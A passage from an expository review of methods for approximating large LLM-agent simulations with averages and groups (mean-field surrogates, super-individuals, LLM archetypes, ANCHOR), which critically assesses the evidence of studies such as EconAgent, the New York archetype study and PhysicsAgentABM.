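**A global signal.** All agents see the same number, such as an inflation rate or one trending list for the whole platform. Itkin proves a result for agents whose states xᵢ change by the rule

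xᵢ(t+1) = a xᵢ(t) + f(g(t)) + noise

where g(t) is the population average, a is a constant and f can be any curve. Averaging over the agents gives g(t+1) = a g(t) + f(g(t)) plus the average noise, which shrinks as 1/√N. The shape of f makes no difference, because every agent puts the same number into it.

The proof also requires each agent's next state to depend linearly on its current state, with the same slope a for every agent. This is Gorman's condition again, and the broader claim about global signals leaves it out. If the slopes differ or the dependence is nonlinear, the current average alone may not be enough to predict the next one, even when every agent sees the same signal. One would also have to know how the states are distributed.

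**A private signal.** Each agent perceives g\* plus an error of its own. Write D for the resulting change in response, A(g\* + error) − A(g\*), with mean m₁ and variance v₁. The mean m₁ is the bias from Jensen's inequality. Averaging over N agents reduces the random part of D to a standard deviation of √(v₁/N) but leaves m₁ untouched. The surrogate's error therefore falls as 1/√N until the random part is about as small as the bias, which happens at

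N\* = v₁/m₁²

Beyond this number of agents, which Itkin calls the knee, the error stays at the floor |m₁|. In the earlier example, where half the agents see 0.4 and half see 0.6, the bias is 0.039 and the standard deviation of the response is 0.11, so the knee is at about eight agents. If the response curve is nearly straight, the bias is close to zero and the knee may be at tens of thousands of agents.

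**A community signal.** Agents are divided into B communities, and everyone in a community perceives the same wrong value. Adding members no longer reduces the error, because they repeat their community's mistake. The same formulas apply with B in place of N. If the response varies between communities with a standard deviation of 0.1 and there is no bias, the expected error with five communities is 0.036, whether the population is a hundred or ten million. With 80 communities it is 0.009. Keeping a separate average for each community removes the error, just as keeping separate counts made the summary exact again in the voter model with two communities.

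In some systems, each agent responds only to the agents it is connected to. Itkin has no formula for this case and predicts only that the error depends on the structure of the network instead of vanishing as N grows. A better summary, called a pair approximation, would also track how often connected pairs of agents are in each combination of states.

| What each agent perceives | Predicted error of a single average as N grows | What would reduce it |
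|---|---|---|
| The same number as everyone else | Falls as 1/√N | More agents |
| The number plus a private error | Falls as 1/√N, then stops at the bias if the response is curved | Averaging the response over the errors |
| The number plus an error shared by a community | Levels off, at a height that falls as 1/√B with the number of communities until it reaches the bias | One average per community |
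| Only its neighbours | Depends on the network, and may grow | Tracking pairs of neighbours |

Itkin proves the formulas in the first three cases. The formula for private and community signals is exact only when the response is a straight line, in which case there is no bias. For a curved response, it is an approximation that works when the errors in perception are small.

Itkin also proposes that the total error of one step is at most a sum of three terms, for interaction between agents, for memory and for curvature. This is explicitly a heuristic. Itkin derives none of the terms and puts no limit on the constant in front of them. (Other parts of the paper measure how much DeepSeek's answers depend on past interactions and bound how a one-step error builds up over a run.)

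In practice, the signal often comes from a recommender, the part of a platform that chooses what each user sees. The social media simulator OASIS offers two kinds of feed, and Itkin tested each in a separate experiment. In the first, on herding, everyone saw the same popularity ranking, and the error of the mean-field prediction effectively vanished. In the second, on polarisation, each community saw a feed tailored to it, and the agents' stance followed a curve fitted to 800 DeepSeek decisions. The error then fell only as the number of communities grew, and using one average per community corrected it. Because the experiments measured different things, they don't isolate the effect of the feed. But Itkin's theory implies that a platform switching from one feed to the other could invalidate a summary without any change to the agents.

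An average may also be unable to represent the quantity of interest. AgentSociety simulates a city in which groups of agents drift towards opposite opinions. The single-average model predicts no polarisation there, because it can't distinguish two equal camps at +1 and −1 from a population of moderates when both average zero.

### Tests on fitted DeepSeek responses

The main test used an economy designed by Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*. Its agents are households that decide each month how willing they are to work and what share of their wealth to spend. Itkin put the household prompts to DeepSeek and fitted a surrogate with twelve parameters to the answers. Six of them define an S-shaped curve for the decision to work, and the other six a similar curve for consumption. Itkin then gave populations of these surrogates global, private and community signals with the same average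 and compared the errors with five predictions:

- Under a global signal the error falls as 1/√N.
- Under a private signal it also falls as 1/√N.
- Under a community signal it does not fall as N grows.
- The community error falls as 1/√B as the number of communities grows.
- One average per community removes most of the community error.

All five predictions held for consumption, where the fitted curve is nearly straight, but two failed for work, where the curve flattens strongly. The error under a private signal stayed at about 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200. When the number of communities rose from 5 to 80, the community error fell by a factor of only 1.93 instead of the predicted 4.

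Itkin worked out the explanation afterwards. The Jensen bias of the fitted work curve is 0.018, exactly equal to the floor. The same bias implies that the community error should fall by a factor of about 2.0, close to the measured 1.93. The explanation reproduces two separate numbers without fitting anything new, which makes it less suspect than most explanations found after the fact.

The position of the knee is less certain. For work, the formula gives about 29 agents, while the simulated errors suggest about 140. Itkin attributes the gap to an approximation in the second estimate. It hardly matters for large simulations, since by either figure a thousand agents are no more accurate than a few hundred. For consumption, the formula gives about 25,000 agents.

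To see whether the results were specific to DeepSeek, Itkin repeated the test on thirteen sets of decisions from models by five developers, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The three main predictions were that the error vanishes under a global signal, remains under a community signal, and shrinks when each community has its own average. All three held for twelve of the thirteen sets. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, for which separate averages reduced the error but had not halved it by 3,200 agents.

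However, whether private errors averaged out depended on the model. The bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, and the knee ranged from about 100,000 agents down to 140. The kind of signal is clear from a simulation's design, but the curvature has to be measured for each model and each decision.

The tests used real language models only to supply decisions for the fit. The populations consisted entirely of fitted curves. The tests therefore confirm that populations with such curves behave as the mathematics predicts, but they can't reveal errors that arise because a curve describes the language model poorly. Itkin acknowledges that the predictions and results entered the project's public record together, so the record doesn't prove which came first.

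### Agents that respond to their neighbours

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, provide the missing comparison with a full reference simulation for the hardest of the four cases. They placed 1,000 agents, each running Mistral 7B, on a network and gave a few of them a political post to share. Every other agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and then decided whether to share it too.

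They first measured how a single agent responds, asking the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, where m of the agent's k contacts had shared the post. The probability of sharing depended on more than the fraction m/k. It was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared, the agent shared a post supporting gun rights with probability 0.82, but each of the other three posts with probability 0.23 or less.

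Baumann and Starnini then predicted how far each post would spread. A single curve that averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts gave wrong predictions, with larger errors on more uneven networks. It overestimated how easily three of the posts would spread and underestimated this for the gun-rights post on a sparse network. A mean-field theory that used the full response, treating m and k separately, closely matched the simulations in which every agent called the language model.

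This is still a mean-field approximation, but it groups agents by their number of contacts. Contrary to the general expectation, averages can work even when agents see only their neighbours, provided that the groups capture what the agents respond to and the network has few short loops, as the theory assumes. The success is less surprising because the agents had no memory and their prompts contained only the post, m and k, so knowing their response left little room for error. Agents that remember earlier exchanges would need a larger measurement.

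Measuring every m for 147 values of k takes roughly two million queries per post, whereas a single run with 1,000 agents probably needs a few thousand. The approach saves queries only when researchers want many runs, because they can reuse the measurements for any network with the same range of contacts.

Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, provides another example. In the original simulation, news of a party spread by word of mouth to 13 agents. Itkin fitted a model to DeepSeek's decisions about whether to pass on an invitation, then simulated the spread on an assumed network of acquaintances, where the news reached 11.4 agents on average. The close match depends on the assumed network, because the average reach varied from about 7 to 19 as the number of acquaintances rose from four to ten. The well-mixed version, in which every informed agent could talk to everyone, clearly overestimated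 the spread, with the news reaching all 25 agents.

Some populations also respond too abruptly for a smooth average to describe. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had 20 agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 choose among 16 positions. A reward drew them towards position 12, a control bonus drew them to position 0, and they gained a little by sitting with their neighbours. A mean-field law, based on the assumption that the agents would stay spread out, predicted that their average distance from position 0 would change smoothly with the size of the reward and the bonus.

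Instead, the agents bunched together in all 72 runs, and the place where they gathered switched abruptly once the control bonus exceeded the largest reward. Near the switching point, identical settings led to different outcomes in different runs, so an average over those runs describes a population that never occurred. The runs had only 20 agents, so they are weak evidence about large populations, and a mean-field theory can in principle use a step in place of a smooth curve. But the results show that a surrogate fitted to a few settings on one side of the step could be badly wrong about the other side.

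### Whether a reproduced result tests behaviour

Reproducing a known result doesn't test how well a surrogate represents the agents if the result would appear whatever the agents did. Itkin found this to be true of one of EconAgent's two best-known results.

Li and colleagues simulated 100 households over 20 years, with GPT-3.5 making the decisions. The simulation reproduced two regularities from real economies. Output grew more slowly when unemployment rose (Okun's law), with a correlation of −0.918, and wages rose more slowly when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve), with a correlation of −0.619. Older rule-based agents had produced a Phillips curve with the wrong sign. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that their agents behaved plausibly.

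Reproducing Okun's law in this simulated economy validates nothing, because fewer workers mean less output by definition. Each working household adds 168 hours of production a month, and real output is production at fixed prices. When Itkin replaced the households with agents that toss a fair coin each month to decide whether to work, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than with the language model.

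The Phillips curve does test behaviour. Wages in EconAgent respond to shortages and surpluses of goods, and no equation links them directly to employment, so a negative correlation appears only if households behave in a certain way. Itkin wrote a rule that makes households more willing to work when prices rise, and fitted a surrogate to decisions made by that rule. The surrogate economy had a correlation of −0.569 (uncertainty 0.138), although the surrogate was fitted only to individual decisions. The correlation disappeared when the link between prices and willingness to work was removed.

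The two papers disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues credited the language model's understanding that people should spend less when unemployed. In Itkin's tests, a mechanism that worked through consumption reached only about −0.43, while one in which willingness to work followed prices reached −0.80. These tests show which mechanisms can produce the published figure in Itkin's reconstruction of the economy, but not which of them operated in the original GPT-3.5 households, whose decisions Itkin did not use.

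Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's decisions gave different correlations for different prompts. When the prompt asked the model to reason before deciding, the correlation was −0.73 with plain wording and −0.66 with more dramatic wording about inflation. Without reasoning, the correlations were −0.43 and +0.04, respectively. Other models with a reasoning prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. *Shachi* (2025) also reran EconAgent with several language models and found that the economies developed differently. So the sign of the Phillips curve is fairly robust as long as the model reasons, but matching −0.619 in particular is partly luck.

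The number of agents also affects the correlation. In the surrogate economy with the hand-written rule, it strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, because averaging over more households removed random noise that had hidden the relationship. A correlation from 100 agents is therefore not comparable with one from 10,000, even if every agent behaves identically in both.

Itkin's remedy is to run agents without any behaviour first and discard every result they reproduce. The same check is useful for grouped simulations. If agents that act by coin toss produce the right total, almost any grouping will too, so matching that total doesn't show whether the groups are good.

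An accurate surrogate for the agents may not be enough to predict results that also depend on the environment. In a simulated stock market, surrogates fitted to the trading decisions of DeepSeek and GPT-4o followed trends and copied other traders, as the published agents did. But the extreme price movements reported for the original simulation appeared only after Itkin increased how strongly trades moved the price.

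### Keeping the language model in the loop

A mean-field approximation can keep the language model. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numerical average with a short text about the state of the population. At each step, some agents read this text together with their own profile and write a response, such as a comment on a rumour. A second language model then reads the responses and updates the text for the next agents.

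Each decision still needs an LLM call, and updating the text adds one more per step. But each agent has less to read, because one summary replaces the messages of many others. The text can also include information that an average loses, such as a split in opinion between two hostile camps.

Mi and colleagues compared the simulated responses with real ones from the Chinese platform Weibo, not with a full reference simulation. When agents using a small model saw the summary, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of responses was 33% lower than when they saw only their own profile and the topic. With further training on Weibo data, it was 47% lower. Showing agents a few recent or popular posts instead of the summary often made the match worse than showing them neither, probably because so few posts are a poor sample of what everyone is saying.

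They also report that removing the summary raises the divergence by 118%, but the version without the summary also lacks the extra training. When neither version has the extra training, the divergence is 0.62 with the summary and 1.05 without it, a rise of about 70%, which is still large for one paragraph of shared text.

*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) criticises the method for not keeping an explicit hidden state for each agent. The basic set-up has little need for one because each agent acts only once. A simulation in which the same agents act repeatedly would need to record how each one has changed.

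Larger language models did worse. Without extra training, the divergence was 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Mi and colleagues found that the larger models gave very similar responses for agents with different profiles. Such a population is easy to summarise, and the summary may be quite accurate about the simulation, but the real population is far more varied.

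## Groups defined by shared attributes: super-individuals and LLM archetypes

Grouping agents that share attributes such as age, income or location is a compromise between using one average for everyone and making a separate language model call for every agent. Ecologists grouped individuals this way long before language models existed, because a realistic model of a fish or insect population may need to represent millions of animals.

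### Super-individuals

The simplest way to save computation is to simulate fewer animals, but this can lose variation and make the results depend heavily on chance. *Super-individuals a simple solution for modelling large populations on an individual basis* (Scheffer, Baveco and colleagues, 1995) proposed giving each simulated animal an extra variable, the number of real animals it represents, which makes it a "super-individual". The same program can then run with one animal per agent, a whole age group per agent, or anything in between. Scheffer and colleagues pointed out that modellers can compare these versions to see whether a result is an artefact of the lumping.

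Parry and Evans (2008) made this comparison for aphids in *A comparative analysis of parallel processing and super-individual methods*. Their simulated aphids started in one cell of a 50 × 50 grid, moved at random, reproduced and died. Crowding increased the share of newborns that grew wings. Each super-individual consisted of aphids with the same starting cell, age and wing type, so its members were very similar to begin with.

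The results were still distorted. Only one setting, 10,000 aphids in groups of ten, kept the density in the central cell within the 95% confidence limits of the full model throughout the run. Even in that setting, the aphids occupied fewer cells and stayed closer to the start than in the full model, an error that a researcher who checked only the density over time would have missed. Groups of 10 to 100 made large simulations 100 to 300 times faster, but Parry and Evans judged the method, as they had implemented it, unsuitable for spatial models of this kind.

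They attribute much of the distortion to how super-individuals died. Each had the same chance of dying as a single aphid, and all its members died with it. If 10,000 aphids each have a 10% chance of dying in a day, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 with or without grouping, but the standard deviation is 30 if they die independently and 300 if they die in groups of 100. In a cell with ten aphids, the chance that all ten die on the same day is one in ten billion if they die independently, but one in ten if they form a single super-individual.

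In *Dynamic Agent Compression*, Wendel and Dibble (2007) avoid this with lossless compression, which groups agents only while they are identical in every respect that affects the model's behaviour. Members still act separately, and any agent that changes leaves the group. Lossy compression also merges agents that are only similar, which saves more but can bias the outcome. In their test, at most 5% of agents were ungrouped at any moment, and lossless compression made a simulation of a million agents about ten times faster. Language-model agents with private memories would benefit much less, since few of them are ever identical.

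### Super agents that think alike

Agents with the same attributes can behave differently. Giabbanelli and Beerman (2024), in *Accelerating Hybrid Agent-Based Models and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, note that two people with the same traits can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they follow different rules. They therefore grouped agents mainly by these rules. Each of their 722 agents had a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted causal links. In the case study on eating fruit, the maps came from data on real people. In the case study on obesity, they were variations on a map built from experts' views.

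The method has three steps:

1. Compare the maps of every two agents that interact, using one of 11 measures of similarity.
2. Divide the social network into groups of similar agents with a community-detection algorithm. Because this step uses existing ties, it doesn't merge two similar agents in distant parts of the network, who might grow apart as they meet different people.
3. In each group, add up each agent's concept values, keep the agent with the median sum and delete the others. Link two of these "super agents" if members of their groups used to interact.

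Over 100 runs, the average outcome stayed at about 0.50 in both case studies. The standard deviation between runs rose from about 0.01 to between 0.018 and 0.098, depending on the network and the measure of similarity. If the standard deviation doubles, the same precision takes four times as many runs. Giabbanelli and Beerman acknowledge that the extra runs could use up part of the savings.

Much of the increase in standard deviation may come from having fewer agents. On one type of network in the fruit study, one measure of similarity left about 60 super agents and another about 124. By the 1/√N rule, averaging over that many agents instead of 722 would raise the standard deviation from 0.011 to 0.038 and 0.027, respectively. The reported values are 0.036 and 0.025, so these groupings did little better than a random selection of agents would. On another type of network, three of five measures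 gave a standard deviation of about 0.023, below the 0.037 expected from the rule, so grouping may have helped there.

The stable average is also weak evidence. The concepts started with values between 0 and 1, and the average of 722 independent numbers spread evenly over that range has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.011. The full model produced almost exactly these figures, so almost any choice of representatives would probably have preserved the average.

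### How LLM archetypes work

A super-individual replaces its members. The LLM archetypes of Chopra and colleagues keep every agent, with its own contacts and infection status, and group only the decisions. At each step of the simulation, the program does the following:

1. It sorts agents by the attributes that appear in the prompt, with numbers such as age and income reduced to bins. Each combination of values is an archetype.
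2. It asks the language model the same yes-or-no question M times for each archetype.
3. It takes the share of yes answers as the estimated probability p̂ that a member of the archetype says yes.
4. It draws each member's action separately, with probability p̂ of a yes.

If archetype k receives the answers ξ₁ to ξ_M, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, then

p̂ₖ = (ξ₁ + … + ξ_M)/M

Chopra and colleagues give the number of queries as K × A, for K archetypes and A kinds of decision. This counts each question once, so asking each one M times takes K × A × M queries per step. With 100 archetypes, two kinds of decision and each question asked three times, that is 600 queries, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. The answers can't all be collected in advance, because the prompts include case numbers from the simulation.

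Drawing actions separately lets members act differently even though they share a probability. It also assumes that their actions are independent once that probability is fixed.

The method relies on the idea, described by Chopra (2025) in *Large Population Models*, that people in very different states often decide in similar ways if they share demographic, socioeconomic and behavioural characteristics. Whether archetypes lose anything depends on what they are compared with. If two agents would send the language model exactly the same prompt, the model gives both the same probability of a yes, so grouping them is lossless in Wendel and Dibble's sense, apart from the error in estimating that probability. The researchers had already removed the individual differences when they chose the bins and left other attributes out of the prompt.

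Archetypes can lose a lot compared with a simulation that uses richer prompts. The New York agents have an occupation, for example, but the prompt doesn't mention it. Suppose half of a group are nurses, who have 20 contacts each and isolate with probability 10%, and half are office workers, who have 4 contacts each and isolate with probability 90%. Half the group isolates, and the average member has 9.2 contacts outside isolation. If everyone instead isolates with probability 50%, half the group still isolates, but the average falls to 6 contacts, so the infection spreads too slowly.

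The language model may not even return the 50%. When a prompt omits occupation, the model answers for a person of unspecified occupation, and that answer may differ from the average over nurses and office workers.

Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that archetypes "may not always capture the desired heterogeneity of individual agents" and call for better ways to select archetypes and interpolate between them. *GenWorld* (2026), which trains smaller models to imitate a large one's decisions, adds that archetypes can reduce agents' ability to adapt during a run. Chopra and colleagues recommend archetypes for large populations and policies that vary by demographic group. They consider individual LLM agents viable for small populations and highly personalised interventions. One could also group agents by their tested behaviour instead of their attributes.

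### The New York study

The simulation used GPT-3.5 to determine whether its 8.4 million New Yorkers were willing to work. With three queries per archetype, each week's decisions took about 400 queries instead of millions. If the 400 include all three queries for each archetype, there were about 133 archetypes with an average of 63,000 agents each.

Chopra and colleagues compared the simulated changes in labour-force participation from December 2020 to March 2021 with official data for each borough. The match improved as they added information to the prompt, first about the disease and then about stimulus payments. With the fullest prompt, the correlation over time was positive in three of the five boroughs, where about five million people live.

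This is weak evidence, because at least three of the five correlations would be positive half the time if the sign of each were an independent coin toss. The improvement with fuller prompts is more encouraging, but Chopra and colleagues note that a language model's training data may include information about the period that people at the time did not have.

They also used the model to map the effect of stimulus payments on employment by zip code, although they had calibrated it only to less detailed borough data. Agents with the same prompt have the same probability of working, wherever they live, so differences between zip codes in the same region mostly reflect who lives in each.

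A second experiment compared three ways of making decisions. Chopra and colleagues first adjusted each version's parameters to past infections and unemployment. They then forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80 weeks. The two versions that used a language model could make 300 queries per step. The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| How agents decide | Agents simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
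|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| A separate LLM query for each agent | 300, scaled up to the city | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Squaring the errors exaggerates the differences. After taking square roots, the archetypes' typical error was about 77% of the fixed rules' error for unemployment and 18% for infections. The advantage for infections is still large, and both gaps are far bigger than the reported uncertainty.

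But the table doesn't show that archetypes are more accurate than individual LLM agents. In the individual version, each agent stood for 28,000 New Yorkers, so it was itself a super-individual. If one person in a thousand is infected, a random sample of 300 contains no infected person about 74% of the time, so a sample that small represents an epidemic poorly. The fixed rules also beat the individual LLM agents, which suggests that the number of agents mattered a lot.

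The experiment therefore compares ways to use 300 queries. The comparison is useful because researchers with small budgets face this choice, and archetypes clearly performed better. It doesn't measure how much accuracy grouping loses, because there was no full reference simulation.

Such a test would be affordable at a smaller scale. It could simulate 10,000 agents twice, once with archetypes and once with a separate query for every agent. With two decisions per agent, the second version would take 20,000 queries per step, or 320,000 over 16 weekly steps. Zheng and colleagues made more than twice as many calls, 800,000, for about $60.

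The comparison with fixed rules has a different weakness. The fixed-rule agents followed the standard infection equation unchanged, with no decision to isolate, so the archetypes' advantage may show only that forecasts improve when agents isolate more as cases rise. A simple formula for that behaviour might have done as well as the language model, but the study didn't test one.

### An error that the whole group shares

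Each archetype's probability comes from very few answers. With M = 3, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true probability is 0.5, even the closest possible estimate is off by 0.17. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/M) = √(0.25/3) ≈ 0.29

Every member of the group acts on the same estimate, so adding members doesn't reduce this error. For a group of n members, the variance of the share who say yes is

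p(1 − p) × [1/M + (1 − 1/M)/n]

The second term in the brackets comes from the members' separate draws and vanishes as the group grows, while the first comes from the queries and remains. If every member had queried the model separately, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. For a group of 63,000 and p = 0.5, that gives a standard deviation of 0.002, compared with 0.29 for the archetype, which is about the same as for a poll of three agents.

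Separate draws don't always prevent identical behaviour either, although Chopra and colleagues say that archetypes avoid the degenerate case in which all members of a group make the same decision. If all M answers agree, the estimate is 0 or 1 and every member does the same thing. When p = 0.5, this happens a quarter of the time with three queries. With one query it always happens, so the archetype makes decisions just as a super-individual does.

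| Queries per archetype (M) | Standard error when p = 0.5 | Chance that all members act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.05 | practically zero |

When a decision is less evenly balanced, the standard error is smaller but the answers are more often unanimous. If a fifth of a group should take some action, three queries will all return "no" about half the time, and then nobody in the group takes it.

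Errors in different archetypes partly cancel. If 133 archetypes of equal size each have a probability of 0.5, the standard error for the whole city is 0.29/√133, or about 0.025. The simulation contains 8.4 million agents, but this standard error is the same as for a poll of 400. If the queries are spread evenly over five boroughs, each borough has about 80 queries and a standard error of 0.056. Chopra and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces the standard error for a borough to 0.025 if each run made new queries. Some of the weekly movement in their borough figures was therefore probably noise from the queries.

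An error lasts for the whole run if the program stores the LLM's first estimate for a group and reuses it. Querying the LLM again at every step produces new errors, which partly cancel over time.

Chopra and colleagues tested one, three and six queries per archetype and found that GPT-3.5 performed significantly better with more queries, as the formula predicts. Repetition removes only random error, although they suggest that it mitigates biased responses. If GPT-3.5 overstates people's willingness to work, it will tend to do so in every repeat.

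When the number of queries is fixed, repeating each query more times means using fewer archetypes. If each archetype makes two decisions, 300 queries can cover 150 archetypes with one query per decision, 50 with three, or 25 with six. Fewer archetypes mean coarser groups, whose members differ more.

Some language models output the probability of each possible next word, which avoids the trade-off. The New York prompt requires "Yes" or "No" before the explanation, so the probabilities of those two words would give p from a single query, without sampling error. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of a yes depends on that reasoning, which varies between queries. The researcher then has to go back to estimating p from repeated queries, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 at p = 0.5 takes 100 queries per archetype.

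## Groups defined by how agents respond to test situations

Attributes such as age and income are useful for grouping only if they indicate how agents will act. Researchers can instead put the agents in a set of test situations and group those that respond alike.

Let rᵢ(a | s) be the probability that agent i takes action a in situation s. The agent's response profile lists these probabilities for every test situation s₁ to s_M:

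rᵢ = ( rᵢ(· | s₁), …, rᵢ(· | s_M) )

The dot stands for all available actions. With only two actions, one number per situation is enough, and the average difference between two agents' numbers measures how differently they behave. Here is the probability that each of three agents stays at home:

| Agent | Attributes | Cases rise nearby | Government advises staying home | A friend falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
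| 1 | 35, office worker | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 35, office worker | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 68, retired | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Agents 1 and 2 would share an archetype based on age and occupation, but their probabilities differ by 0.57 on average. Agents 1 and 3 have neither attribute in common, yet their profiles are identical. (Two language-model agents with the same listed attributes can differ like this only if something else in their prompts differs, such as a biography or a memory.)

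Measuring profiles takes many model calls. If two identical agents each stay home with probability 0.5 and a program asks each of them five times, the two estimates will differ by about 0.25 on average. Testing an agent in ten situations, five times each, takes 50 calls, as many as simulating it for 50 steps. Testing every agent therefore saves calls only if the simulation is long, the tests are few or the researcher reuses the profiles in many runs.

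Economists classify people in a similar way. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes such games in 134 Honduran villages and classifies players by how they responded to the others' earlier contributions. About 48% were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 8.5% were free riders. Another 3% gave most when others gave a middling amount. The remaining 40% were classed as "other". These players may not behave alike, so no single player could safely represent them.

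The groups also depend on how distance between agents is measured. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compares strategies that language models wrote for cooperation games. The main axis of variation, which broadly tracks how often a strategy cooperates, explains 61.2% of the differences between strategies. The next axis, which captures how a strategy responds to the other players' cooperation, explains only 9.2%. A distance measure dominated by the main axis could group a strategy that cooperates after others cooperate with one that cooperates after others defect, if the two cooperate equally often. They would react in opposite ways if the other players changed.

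A profile should also record what agents do, because their descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) briefly surveyed agents based on nine open models about their preferences and openness, then let them talk to each other. The conversations followed some broad trends expected from the agents' survey answers, but systematically failed more detailed tests of consistency with those answers.

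### How ANCHOR forms groups

Venkatesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsAgentABM*, built a simulator around groups of agents that respond alike. Its grouping method, ANCHOR, has four stages:

1. A neural network summarises each agent's position in the social network as a list of numbers. The program adds the agent's attributes and sorts the agents into coarse groups.
2. Every agent goes through short simulations of diagnostic scenarios, such as a new policy or a restriction on movement. The program records the agent's actions and reasoning and looks for recurring patterns, called motifs. One motif is cutting contacts much more in the community than at work. The agent's profile is the frequency of each motif.
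3. In each group, the agent whose profile is closest to the group's average becomes the anchor. A language model judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether other agents follow the same decision logic as the anchor. The program learns a new description of the agents that fits these judgements and uses it to regroup them.
4. The program reassigns agents near the boundary between groups. It also merges groups with very similar profiles and splits groups that are too mixed.

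To reassign an agent, the program scores each group by multiplying the similarity between the agent's profile and the group's average profile by the share of the agent's neighbours that belong to the group. Suppose an agent has a similarity of 0.9 to group A, which contains 20% of its neighbours, and 0.6 to group B, which contains 70%. The scores are 0.18 and 0.42, so the agent joins group B although it behaves more like group A.

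The voter model with two communities gives a good reason to include the network. All its agents behaved alike, but their totals were lumpable only when each community had its own group. The rule also means that ANCHOR's final groups are based partly on the network, and some members may respond differently from the rest.

In a simulation of 1,000 people during COVID-19, ANCHOR found four groups. Stable responders adapted smoothly, environment-driven responders reacted mainly to outside restrictions, and self-regulating responders reduced their contacts on their own initiative. Volatile responders changed their behaviour a lot, and inconsistently. The volatile group may have the same problem as the "other" class in Honduras, because agents can all be unpredictable without resembling one another.

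### From group rates to individual transitions

PhysicsAgentABM doesn't use the anchor's decisions for the whole group. At each step it estimates, for each group, the rate of every possible change of state, such as from susceptible to exposed. Language-model agents produce one estimate from the group's current make-up, recent policies and the state of neighbouring groups. A neural network trained on past data produces another. The program combines them, weighting each by a confidence c:

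λ = (c_LLM λ_LLM + c_neural λ_neural) / (c_LLM + c_neural)

If the language model's estimate is 0.10 with confidence 3 and the neural network's is 0.02 with confidence 1, the combined rate is 0.08. Another small network sets the confidences, so the balance can shift over time. When Singapore announced a lockdown, for example, the weight moved towards the language model, which could read about the new policy.

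The program then adjusts the group's rate for each agent, using that agent's attributes, memory and neighbours. An agent with many infected contacts might get a rate of 0.12, and an isolated one 0.04. Finally, the program picks each agent's outcome at random, weighting each possible change by its rate and "no change" by 1. The first agent becomes exposed with probability 0.12/1.12, or 10.7%, and the second with probability 3.8%. If an infected agent has a rate of 0.30 for recovery and 0.02 for death, the probabilities are 22.7% for recovery, 1.5% for death and 75.8% for staying infected.

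Members of these groups can have different probabilities of taking an action, unlike members of an LLM archetype, which all share the same one. But an error in a group's rate still affects every member, and with four groups that is a quarter of the population on average.

### The Singapore test

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the system on Singapore's first 1,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases, from 23 January to 14 April 2020. The system learned from 28 days of data, forecast the next seven days, and repeated this for later periods. Their comparison included a conventional multi-agent simulation, in which a language model reasons separately for every agent.

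The F1 score measures how well a method predicts which transitions occur. It combines the share of predicted transitions that were right with the share of actual transitions that the method found, and here it weights each type of transition equally. PhysicsAgentABM scored 0.81, and the individual LLM agents scored 0.62. PhysicsAgentABM's Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.16, compared with 0.65 for the individual agents (lower is better). Its predictions of when a transition would happen were off by 1.92 days on average, compared with 3.37 for the individual agents.

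These differences are large, but the test is narrow. Everyone in the data was a confirmed case, so all 1,000 agents eventually became infected, and the system only had to predict when each would be infected, not whether. The data also lack exposure dates, so Venkatesh and colleagues marked each patient as exposed five to seven days before the infection date. A model that learns this interval can predict most moves from exposed to infected.

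The reported success during the lockdown is weak evidence for a similar reason. The system correctly forecast that infections would fall in April, but the file held only the first 1,000 cases, so recorded infections had to stop after the thousandth, with or without a lockdown.

The behaviour in the test was also partly invented. GPT-4o expanded the patients' records into fuller profiles, and the simulated patients then responded to the diagnostic scenarios. The four groups therefore describe how language-model agents given these profiles behave, and may not describe the real patients.

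In Venkatesh and colleagues' own results for finance, their system, PhysicsAgentABM, had a worse negative log-likelihood (0.49) than the individual LLM agents (0.29) or a single LLM agent (0.36). This measure penalises a method for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The results contradict their statement that the system was best on every measure in all three domains tested.

The finance test provides little evidence about grouping. It compared the mood of each of 100 simulated traders with the state of the US stock market that day. The right answer was therefore the same for every trader, so a method that erased all differences between them could get a perfect score.

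### How much of the gain comes from grouping

PhysicsAgentABM adds a neural network as well as groups, so its advantage over individual LLM agents could come from either. Removing parts of the system helps to separate the two. These are the results for Singapore:

| Version | Groups | Neural network | F1 (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual LLM agents | no | no | 0.62 | 0.65 | 300 |
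| Full system without groups | no | yes | 0.63 | 0.39 | 283 |
| Language model only | yes | no | 0.66 | 0.27 | 35.8 |
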